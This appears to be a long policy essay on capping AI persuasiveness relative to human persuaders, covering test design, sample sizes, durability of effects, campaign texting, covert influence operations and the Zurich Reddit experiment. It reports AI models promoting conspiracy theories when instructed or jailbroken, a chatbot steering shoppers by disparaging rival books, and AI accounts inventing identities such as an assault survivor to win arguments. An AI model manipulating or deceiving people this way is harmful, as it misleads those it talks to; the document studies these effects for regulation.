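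Reporting "no significant difference" between the AI and the humans would not be enough, because a small experiment can almost guarantee that result. With 50 conversations on each side and the same spread in the data as in the slowed-AI comparison, the confidence interval would be about ±8 points, so even the unrestricted AI's 4-point lead would usually not be statistically significant. A non-inferiority test removes the incentive to run a small study, because a wide interval makes the test harder for the developer to pass.

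A narrow interval requires a large sample. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so halving it takes four times as many. The comparison between the slowed AI and the coached debaters used 2,477 conversations and had an interval of about ±1.65. Narrowing that to ±0.5 would take (1.65/0.5)², or about 11 times as many, for a total of roughly 27,000 conversations.

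Even then, an AI exactly as persuasive as the humans would have only an even chance of passing with a margin of 0.5. Half the time, its estimate would be slightly above zero, putting the top of the interval above the margin. The next table shows roughly how many conversations such an AI would need for an 80% chance of passing, if the data were as spread out as in that comparison.

| Margin | Conversations needed |
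|---|---|
| 3 pp | 1,500 |
| 2 pp | 3,400 |
| 1 pp | 14,000 |
| 0.5 pp | 55,000 |

With a margin of zero, the developer would have to prove that its AI is less persuasive than the humans, and an AI exactly as persuasive as them would fail about 97% of the time, no matter how large the test. A regulator who wants affordable tests will therefore end up with a margin of 2 or 3 points, which is a substantial concession when the disputed lead is about 4 points.

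### The shortage of experts

The main obstacle is finding enough elite debaters, not money. At the rates Hackenburg and colleagues paid, 27,000 conversations would cost about £280,000 in pay and bonuses for listeners and debaters, which is little for a large AI company. But if humans held the same share of the conversations as in their study, they would have to hold nearly 12,000. Each of the 43 coached debaters held about 25, so the test would need about 470 available elite debaters.

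Giving more of the conversations to the AI wouldn't solve this. With 1,081 human conversations, even an unlimited number of AI conversations would narrow the interval only from ±1.65 to about ±1.2, because the uncertainty about the humans would remain. Having the same 43 debaters hold far more conversations would help, but only up to a point. If the standard deviation between debaters is 0.7 points, a sample of 43 leaves about ±0.2 points of uncertainty however many conversations each debater has.

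A regulator could measure the human baseline once and compare every later AI with that figure. This would be much cheaper, but the humans and the AI would no longer have listeners from the same pool in the same weeks. In the 2026 experiments, pooling AI's results across experiments changed its lead over the elite debaters by 1.4 points, which is most of a 2-point margin.

A better compromise would be to keep one AI as a fixed reference. The regulator would measure it against human experts in a large test, and developers would then compare each new AI with the reference on fresh listeners, without recruiting human persuaders. If the reference trailed the humans by 1 point and a new AI beat the reference by 2, the new AI would be an estimated 1 point above the humans. That estimate would include the uncertainty of both comparisons. The method assumes that the gap between the reference and the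 humans stays the same as listeners get used to AI, so the regulator would have to repeat the human test periodically.

### Testing again

Test results go out of date quickly. The two versions of GPT-4o had the same name and about the same size, but a certificate for the first would have been weak evidence about the second. If a rule allowed a lead of 3 points and the first version had only just matched the humans, the update alone would have put the second over the limit. A rule would therefore have to require new tests after any significant post-training, not only when a company releases a model under a new name.

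Instructions are a harder problem because the café owner writes her own. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the choice of instructions can nearly double or halve a model's persuasive effect, and that instructions that make one model more persuasive can make another less so. Testing GPT-5 only with the instructions that worked best in 2025 would have seriously understated how persuasive it can be.

Testing every plausible set of instructions isn't practical either. Suppose an AI is exactly as persuasive as the human experts under each of eight sets of instructions, and has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the results were independent, its chance of passing all eight would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. In practice, all eight tests could share one human group, which would correlate the results and raise that chance, but many compliant AIs would still fail.

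Developers would do better to try many sets of instructions on small groups of people, or on simulated listeners, and then run one full test against human experts with the set that seemed strongest. The full test needs new listeners because the best score in a search is usually partly due to luck. An outside tester should also do some of the searching, because the developer has a conflict of interest.

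## Whether the effect is stable across topics, audiences and time

A test of an AI's persuasiveness covers a few subjects, one group of listeners and one point in time. The café owner's agent will argue about a street that no test included, with neighbours who did not sign up for a survey. A test result helps a regulator only if a test in that setting would give a similar result.

An absolute cap requires the AI's own effect to be stable, while a relative cap requires only a stable lead over humans. Under a relative cap, the AI's effect can vary from subject to subject as long as the human effect varies with it. Suppose an agent moves people by 20 points on street closures and 6 points on the death penalty, while good campaigners move them by 16 and 2. The agent's lead is 4 points on both subjects, so a regulator with a relative cap could test either and reach the same verdict. With an absolute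 cap of 10 points, the agent would fail on street closures and pass on the death penalty.

Experiments that measure only how persuasive AI is are easier to run because they don't require human persuaders, and they cover more countries and more kinds of decision. The evidence on how much more persuasive AI is than humans is narrower, but a cap set relative to a human baseline depends on that comparison.

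### AI's lead across issues and listeners

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with laypeople and debaters on ten UK policies. AI was ahead by a statistically significant margin on all ten, but its lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. If a cap allowed a lead of 5 points, the same AI could comply on one policy and far exceed the limit on another.

Some of this spread is chance. If the conversations were divided evenly, each policy had about 650 with AI and 420 with humans, which gives each lead a 95% interval of roughly ±2.5 points. Ten estimates with that much noise would typically spread over about 4 points even if the true lead were identical on every policy. The actual spread was 6.6 points, which suggests that the true lead varies between policies, with a standard deviation of very roughly 1.7 points. The debaters had also picked the ten policies on which they expected to do best, so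 AI's lead might be larger on subjects they would have avoided.

The researchers then divided listeners in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, into 49 overlapping subgroups. AI had a statistically significant lead of 3.3 to 9.0 points in 45 of them. The results for the other four don't rule out a lead, because small subgroups give wide intervals. AI's lead didn't depend on the humans' approach either. It was 6.0 points over the 71% of human conversations in which the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts.

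Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly changed AI's lead over humans after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the policy and 5.4 points among those who knew more. It was also much larger among listeners who initially disagreed with the policy.

This is fairly good news for a relative cap, but all the listeners were adults who take paid surveys and are fluent in English. The experiments did not include children or people under authoritarian governments, two groups Radsch worries about.

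### Room to move

AI's larger lead among opponents may be partly because they have more room to move. Suppose AI closes a fifth of the distance between a listener's rating and 100, and a human campaigner closes a tenth. If a listener starts at 20, AI moves him 16 points and the campaigner 8, a lead of 8. If a listener starts at 80, AI moves her 4 points and the campaigner 2, a lead of 2. AI moves both listeners twice as far as the campaigner does, but its lead is four times as large with the opponent.

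There may also be a real difference in skill, because opponents have objections and AI may be especially good at answering them. The ratings alone can't separate the two explanations.

An experiment on investment advice shows how much the scope for changing people's choices can matter. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had online participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which would leave them with more money whatever the market did. Some participants had an adviser, who promoted a randomly chosen fund. The adviser was either GPT-5 mini or another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose the promoted fund.

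Which fund was better depended on how much the investor had put in. The fund with the lower management fee was better for people who invested larger sums, and 87.7% of them chose it without advice. The other fund was better for people who invested less, but only 28.1% of them chose it without advice. The table compares the lay advisers with a chatbot that investors believed their bank had provided. Each effect is the increase in the share of investors who chose the promoted fund, relative to investors without advice.

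| Amount invested | Promoted fund | Chose it without advice | Human effect | AI effect | AI's lead | AI effect ÷ human effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Better | 87.7% | 4.0 pp | 5.6 pp | 1.6 pp | 1.4 |
| Larger | Worse | 12.3% | 17.2 pp | 39.8 pp | 22.6 pp | 2.3 |
| Smaller | Better | 28.1% | 38.3 pp | 57.5 pp | 19.2 pp | 1.5 |
| Smaller | Worse | 71.9% | 4.8 pp | 9.2 pp | 4.4 pp | 1.9 |

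AI's lead ranged from 1.6 to 22.6 points, even though the chatbot and the task were the same throughout. The lead was small wherever most investors would have chosen the promoted fund anyway. People who invested more were also more financially literate, but that can't explain the pattern, because the lead varied just as widely within each group.

A rule would therefore have to specify the mix of starting opinions, for example that half the listeners begin opposed, and require reweighting if the sample doesn't match it.

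Greubel and colleagues also ran a small exploratory comparison with 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers. With both versions of the chatbot combined, AI led these professionals by 6.4 points when the adviser promoted the better fund and by 3.6 when the adviser promoted the worse one. Its leads over lay advisers were 8.5 and 14.0 points. Because each figure for professionals is based on only about 100 investors, the intervals are roughly ±8 and ±10 points, and it is unclear whether AI was more persuasive than the professionals.

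### AI's own effect in other countries and domains

AI's own persuasive effect varies more than its lead over humans did across the ten UK policies. Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before three national elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). In the US, 2,306 people exchanged messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

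Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average US effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, while voters in Canada and Poland who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by up to 10 points. About one person in 25 in the US changed which candidate they intended to vote for, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland.

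The researchers attribute the chatbots' success to politeness and evidence, since chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive. That doesn't explain why the chatbots worked better in Canada and Poland. Nationality is probably not the reason, because the same researchers found effects of 10 points or more in Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Perhaps the effect was larger there because few people had thought much about psychedelics, whereas Americans had spent years making up their minds about Trump.

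If settled opinions are the explanation, they probably limit human campaigners too, so AI's lead over those campaigners might vary less than its effect. This is a guess, because Vargiu and Nai compare the chatbots with political advertising, which typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, rather than with human canvassers.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also used AI to reduce belief in conspiracies in a 2024 experiment. The 2026 figures compare belief before and after the conversation, without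 a control group, but in earlier experiments of this kind, belief hardly changed among people who had discussed something else.

Costello and colleagues estimated how far apart participants' views ended up depending on which side the AI argued. The gap was 18.3 points for theories about Area 51, a US military base, and 38.7 for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job. It was 17.5 points among the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 among the most persuadable quarter. Participants who trusted AI changed their views more and frequent AI users changed theirs less, while politics, age and race made no reliable difference.

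The choice of model mattered even more. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, while GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points because it usually argued against the theory. A regulator who tested GPT-5.2 on conspiracy theories would conclude that it falls below any human baseline, but the test would not measure how persuasive the model is on subjects where it follows instructions. GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, was highly persuasive about the minimum wage and college tuition. Testers therefore have to choose subjects on which the model will argue as instructed.

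The effect also depends on whether the facts support the AI's side. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it remained about as good at debunking conspiracy theories, but its effect when promoting them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory, but it was also less persuasive when it did. An accuracy rule could therefore weaken an agent considerably when its conclusion is false, though probably not when it argues about street closures, where both sides have plenty of true facts.

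The largest effect came from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed these near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. A chatbot that showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally raised this only to 26.8%. When the chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% chose one, with no significant differences between the five models tested.

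The promotion changed the choices of about 34 in every 100 people. This is a large effect, though it can't be compared directly with a 13-point shift on an opinion scale. It is probably large because most people have no fixed view about which unfamiliar novel to read, and lose little by taking a suggestion. Those who talked to the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so they seem to have been content with it.

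The chatbot's methods differed from those in the policy conversations. Its success was most strongly associated with warning about the other books or describing them flatly, rather than with praising the sponsored ones. A limit on factual claims might work for political persuasion but would not address these methods. The finance experiment raises a similar doubt about throttling. The AI's replies were longer than the human advisers', but the conversation features that Greubel and colleagues measured explained little of its lead. Both analyses are correlational, so a throttle might still help.

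### What research on advertising would predict

This variation seems at odds with the well-known results of *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020), which tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average advertisement changed opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

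The results varied between experiments by no more than chance could explain. Attacks worked about as well as positive messages, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. If AI persuasion were this uniform, one test on one topic would be enough.

An effect can look uniform because it is small. One advertisement could be twice as effective as another and still differ from it by only about a point, which is hard to detect even with a large sample. If an AI with an average effect of 13 points were twice as persuasive on one subject as on another, the difference would be 8 or 9 points and easy to detect. So finding that advertisements differ by a point or less does not rule out large proportional differences, and does not show that AI's effect would be stable.

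Hewitt, Broockman and Coppock later analysed a complete archive of advertising experiments and found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited use in predicting which would do well, and what predicted success in one context didn't always do so in another.

Other kinds of message are just as unpredictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The better option typically had only a small advantage on average. The 95% prediction intervals, which show the range of results to expect from a new study, included results in which the option that was better on average did worse, even when the analysis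 took account of several conditions that might matter.

A regulator therefore can't predict an AI's effect on an untested subject from theory, and the instructions that make it most persuasive on one subject may not do so on another. By comparison, AI's lead on UK policies is unusually dependable, since AI was ahead on all ten, but the size of that lead is harder to predict.

### Five to ten months later

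The results vary much more over time than across policies. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. Of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months).

| | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
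| Humans' effect | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| AI's lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) |

At the follow-up, about 14% of AI's persuasive effect remained, and the human effect was no longer detectable. AI's lead over humans had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and nearly a third of the listeners did not take part. But return rates were similar for the AI and human groups, and AI still led after adjustments for the missing listeners.

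Most of the fading probably happens early. According to the *Vanguard* report, about half of AI's effect remained after one month in British experiments, and about a third in the US. If the effect halved every month, 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.01 after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points, which suggests that the fading slows and a small part of the effect lasts. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and subjects.

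Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, when the listeners received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. The AI's lead was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, down from 14.7 points at the time of the conversations.

Whether an AI complies can therefore depend on when it is tested. With a margin of 3 points, the AI in the policy experiments is over the limit straight after the conversation, when it leads by 5.6 points. Ten months later it is within the limit, because the top of the interval is 2.4 points. Which result matters more depends on what the persuader wants. For a donation, a purchase or a signature, it is the immediate one, because the listener acts at once and the action stands even if the effect fades. For a vote that is months away, the later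 effect matters more. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) quote Kalla and Broockman's review of campaign experiments, which found that early persuasion had faded by election day.

Waiting ten months for every test would be impractical, since the developer may have updated the model by then. A regulator could test each AI immediately and run occasional follow-ups to learn how quickly such effects fade. Testing a single conversation also reveals little about an agent that contacts the same person repeatedly. The café owner's agent could message the neighbour every week, and nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or just maintain it. In the quiz experiment that compared Claude with paid human persuaders, Claude's lead shrank over ten questions, which suggests that listeners can become more resistant, at least when they notice the AI giving wrong answers.

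Corrections can also undo the effect. Costello and colleagues' jailbroken GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. A second conversation that rebutted its false claims then lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving participants more sceptical than when they started. But the participants had agreed to be in a study and received the correction immediately, whereas a voter may never receive one.

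### Difference or ratio

Capping the ratio of the AI effect to the human effect has a clear advantage over capping the difference, because the ratio depends less on how much room listeners have to move. In the finance experiment, the ratio stayed between 1.4 and 2.3 while AI's lead varied from 1.6 to 22.6 points.

The ratio of AI's effect to the human effect becomes useless, however, when the human effect is small. It rose from 1.8 (12.9/7.3) straight after the policy conversations to almost 5 (1.9/0.4) at the follow-up, even though AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The true human effect at the follow-up could also have been quite different from 0.4. If AI's lead was 1.5 points, the ratio would be 2 for a human effect of 1.5, 16 for a human effect of 0.1, and undefined for a human effect of zero.

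The reason lies in how errors combine. When the errors are small, the standard error of a ratio, as a share of the ratio itself, is approximately:

√[(s(AI)/E(AI))² + (s(human)/E(human))²]

Here s(AI) and s(human) are the standard errors of the two effects. The elite debaters had an effect of 8.3 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so the last fraction was about 9%. At the follow-up, the human effect of 0.4 had a standard error of about 0.8, nearly twice the effect. The approximation no longer holds when an error is that large, but it shows that the problem comes from dividing by a small, uncertain human effect. Using the difference between the two effects avoids that division.

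Even the fairly steady ratios in the finance experiment are less reliable than they look. The lowest, 1.4, is based on an estimated human effect of 4.0 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 10.

A cap on the ratio can also be lenient where persuasion is strongest. Among people who invested smaller sums, a chatbot promoting the better fund had 1.5 times the effect of a human adviser. It would just satisfy a cap of 1.5, yet it changed the choices of 19 more people in every 100 than the adviser did. On a subject where humans move listeners by 0.4 points, the same cap would limit the AI to 0.6, and that 0.2-point difference is too small to measure and probably too small to matter. A cap on the difference is easier to test and reflects how many more people the AI persuades. Its main weakness is that it depends on listeners' starting opinions, but testers can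 reduce this by fixing the mix of opinions in the test.

### One cap or several

On this evidence, no single margin over the human baseline would suit every kind of persuasion. AI led the canvassers by 14.7 points on donations, and a margin wide enough to allow that lead would hardly restrict political persuasion. If the margin were strict enough for politics, almost any successful fundraising agent would exceed it.

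A separate number for each domain is more realistic, at least for policy opinions in typed conversation. AI led there on every policy, and its lead did not vary greatly between most kinds of listener. But the test would have to average over many topics. If the true lead varies between policies with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, testing ten policies leaves about ±1 point of uncertainty about the average lead across the domain, however many people take part. Testing 40 would reduce this to about ±0.5. The debaters spent about eight paid hours researching ten policies, so testers would have to pay for around 32 hours to keep the same preparation per policy, or accept a weaker baseline.

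An average for the domain could also hide a subject where AI's lead is unusually large. The café owner's agent might run on a model that leads human campaigners by 3 points on average but by 7 on local traffic. Testing every use separately would catch this, but no café owner could afford it, since even a 2-point margin requires about 3,400 conversations. A bank that gives the same chatbot to millions of customers could afford its own test and would have more reason to run one, because the finance experiment leaves AI's lead over professional advisers so uncertain. A regulator could therefore set one cap for each domain and require separate tests only for agents that many people use to make costly decisions.

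Each of these caps needs a human baseline, but the experiments on elections, petitions, conspiracy theories and book choice had no human persuaders to provide one. The book experiment compared the chatbot with a search page. A good bookseller might get far more customers to choose a promoted book than the search page's 22%, which would make the chatbot's 61% less remarkable. The election experiments are the only ones here from Canada and Poland, so those countries have no human baseline either. For these uses, a regulator could set an absolute cap today but would have to recruit human persuaders before setting a relative one.

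## Persuasion outside the laboratory

How far an AI shifts public opinion depends on how many people it talks to and how long they stay persuaded, as well as on how persuasive it is:

total influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

The cap restricts only the effect per conversation.

### An AI at exactly human strength

Suppose a national campaign hires 20 people to text voters. Each holds four conversations an hour, about the pace of the policy experiments, for six hours a day over 20 days, for a total of 9,600. If one voter in 100 is willing to talk, the team has to text 960,000 people to get that many conversations. A rival campaign uses an AI agent that is exactly as persuasive as the team. The agent can hold any number of conversations at once, so it texts 20 million voters.

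| | Human team | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 960,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations | 9,600 | 200,000 |
| Effect per conversation | 9.7 pp | 9.7 pp |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 14% | 14% |
| Total lasting shift | 13,000 points | 272,000 points |

The calculation uses the coached debaters' effect of 9.7 points, which the slowed AI matched, and the 14% of AI's effect that remained at the follow-up months later. The totals add up everyone's shift on the 100-point scale, so the agent's 272,000 points are equivalent to moving 2,720 people from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and the team's total is equivalent to moving 130. If each campaigner held five conversations at a time, the agent would still have about four times the team's influence.

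The agent in this example complies with the strictest human-level cap, which cuts its influence by about 30% but leaves it 21 times as influential as the team. Throttling its replies wouldn't change that, because it could still talk to everyone at once.

The café owner, by contrast, could hold all of her campaign's conversations herself. If 300 people live near her street and 30 are willing to talk, that would take her about eight hours. Her agent can't reach anyone she can't, so its main advantage is that it is more persuasive than she is, and the cap would remove that.

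### What it costs to persuade a voter

The example assumes that someone can get 200,000 people to talk to an AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

The estimate starts from a survey experiment with 5,198 people. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college tuition for state residents, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three policies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Both experiments used videos as the human comparison, so the $100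 is the cost of advertising and doesn't apply to human conversation.

The researchers calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the price of reaching one person by the lasting effect on that person. Campaign practitioners told them that YouTube advertisements cost about $50 per 1,000 showings, or $0.05 each. The researchers assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect when people see it in ordinary life, so a 5-point effect in a survey shrinks to 0.05 points, or 0.0005 persuaded voters per showing. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter.

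For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 for a chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a survey platform | $2.39 | $48 |

Here they divided by the full 5 points, with no reduction for ordinary life.

The result depends almost entirely on this difference in treatment. The 1% was the lowest estimate in a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose answers ranged up to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose it because political advertising often has very small effects in the field and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median estimate, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Advertising becomes cheaper than the cheapest chatbot if it keeps more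 than about 2% of its survey effect. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than the paid participants on Prolific. They also defined a "persuaded voter" as someone who supports a policy in a survey, and did not measure votes. However, newer models may be more persuasive, and doubling the effect would halve the cost per persuaded voter. Given these uncertainties, the estimate doesn't establish which method is cheaper.

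The breakdown of the chatbot's costs is more reliable than the comparison with advertising. Of the $3.68 for a conversation through ordinary Meta advertisements, $3.63 paid for the advertising and 5 cents for running the AI. A human who was paid $20 an hour and held four conversations in that time would cost $5 per conversation, a hundred times as much as the AI. But the human's campaign would also have to buy the advertising, so the full cost per conversation would be $8.63 with a human and $3.68 with the AI. If the two were equally persuasive, the AI would deliver about 2.3 times as much persuasion per dollar, which still matters for a cost-effectiveness measure like Karnofsky's tripwire.

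### Getting people to talk

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that attention is the main constraint. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He also cites the published version of the cost estimate, $48 to $75.

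The same study includes a small field trial of how many people accept a political chat with an AI. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 Meta users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The researchers calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. They suspect these estimates are too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors.

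Low engagement also reduces how much AI gains from being able to hold many conversations at once. Suppose that voters in the worked example get tired of political texts and only one in 1,000 will talk. The AI's 20 million texts then produce 20,000 conversations instead of 200,000. The human team can still fill its time with 9,600 conversations by texting 9.6 million people, so the AI holds only about twice as many conversations as the team, down from 21 times as many.

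### AI in election campaigns

Campaigns are already trying this. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant from Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The assistant offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, which is again about 0.9% (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

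According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, those conversations took place in less than three weeks. The typical canvasser in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took a whole career to hold that many. Taylor won easily, but neither news report gives a measurement of the assistant's effect on the vote. If it had worked as well as the chatbots tested before the 2024 presidential election, when about one in 25 American participants changed their intended vote, it would have changed roughly 400 votes.

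Other companies make larger claims. In July 2026, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*) that his company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. He said 5 to 10% of people respond, so most replies presumably go no further than a message or two. Convos worked on ten campaigns in its first year and wanted more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many. These are the companies' own figures, and outsiders can't easily check them because, according to Santalucia, clients don't like to publicise their use of AI.

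It is uncertain whether texting can influence people much. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* describes research in which political texts in general had only a small effect on turnout. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that texting worked until campaigns overused it. If she is right, campaigns could also overuse cheap AI texting until it stops working.

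### Covert influence operations

Covert propagandists have used AI mostly to write articles and posts, and they have struggled to find readers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, Claude produced content for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with matching accounts on X and more than 250 fake commenters. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response from real people.

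Another operation, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, used census and electoral data to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia. It ran about a thousand fake accounts, and its own dashboards showed millions of views. Anthropic couldn't verify those figures, and the system let users choose how many artificial views each target should receive.

The operations with the widest real audiences already had a broadcaster. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user aired Claude's scripts on a local radio station every day. That supports Simon's argument, since the others lacked distribution, which better writing couldn't supply. But Anthropic often stops operations before they build an audience, so its cases may understate what they could have achieved. Anthropic also describes someone who cloned a real activist's account and used it to talk with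 his contacts inside Iran. That operation had few people to reach, but it could exploit their existing trust in the activist.

OpenAI has found similar activity. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists four covert influence operations among its case studies. In June, the company reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of accounts that were probably from China.

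None of these cases provides an estimate of persuasive effect that a regulator could compare with a human baseline. Views and replies show how widely a message spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

### The Zurich experiment

One experiment counted changed minds outside a paid survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for its persuasion tests. They described the results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

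For each of 1,061 posts, the researchers randomly chose one of three methods for generating a reply. The generic method gave the AI only the post. The personalised method added the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their Reddit history. The third method used a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had won deltas, the forum's mark of a changed view. The system generated 16 candidate replies to each post, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a delay, usually about 15 minutes.

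| Who replied | Share of replies that won a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% (13 to 25) |
| Generic AI | 16.8% (12 to 23) |
| AI trained on winning replies | 9.0% (5 to 14) |
| Human users | 2.7% (2 to 3) |

The researchers also compared the AI with individual users. The personalised version ranked in the 99th percentile of all regular commenters, and in the 98th among experts who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

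The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and it drew widespread condemnation. The posters had not consented, and the forum bans AI-written comments. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would stop trusting that others on the forum were real.

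The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that they had checked every comment for harm. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and would not block publication. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

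The draft is still evidence, but the AI's success rate may be too high. Posters had deleted more than half of the posts by the end, leaving 478, and they may have been more likely to delete a post when nobody had persuaded them. If the three groups were about the same size, counting every deleted post as a failure would still give the AI a success rate of about 7%, more than twice the human rate.

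A deeper problem with the comparison to humans is that the researchers randomly assigned posts among the three AI methods but never to a human. The 2.7% comes from whatever replies people chose to write, including careless ones, while the AI replied only to posts it could answer without recent news. The comparison with experts makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but the experts also chose their own posts. Some of the AI's replies also relied on invented experience, such as having survived an assault, so part of its success may have come from manipulation that might also have helped a human.

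The comparison between the AI methods is more reliable because assignment was random. Personal information made little difference, as in the later experiments on British political issues. The experiment suggests that AI can persuade people who aren't being paid to pay attention, at least if they have asked strangers to argue with them, but it can't provide a human baseline for a cap. A regulator couldn't repeat it without deceiving people in the same way, so official tests will probably have to rely on volunteers who know they are in a study.

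### Labels

A common proposal is to make agents disclose that they are AI. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to disclose in the first text message that a virtual assistant is texting, according to NPR.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to have little effect on how persuasive the conversation is. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude told some people that it was an AI and others that it was human. Its average effect was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two versions was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Disclosure could therefore have reduced the effect, but probably by no more than about a sixth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated also did not make them less persuasive.

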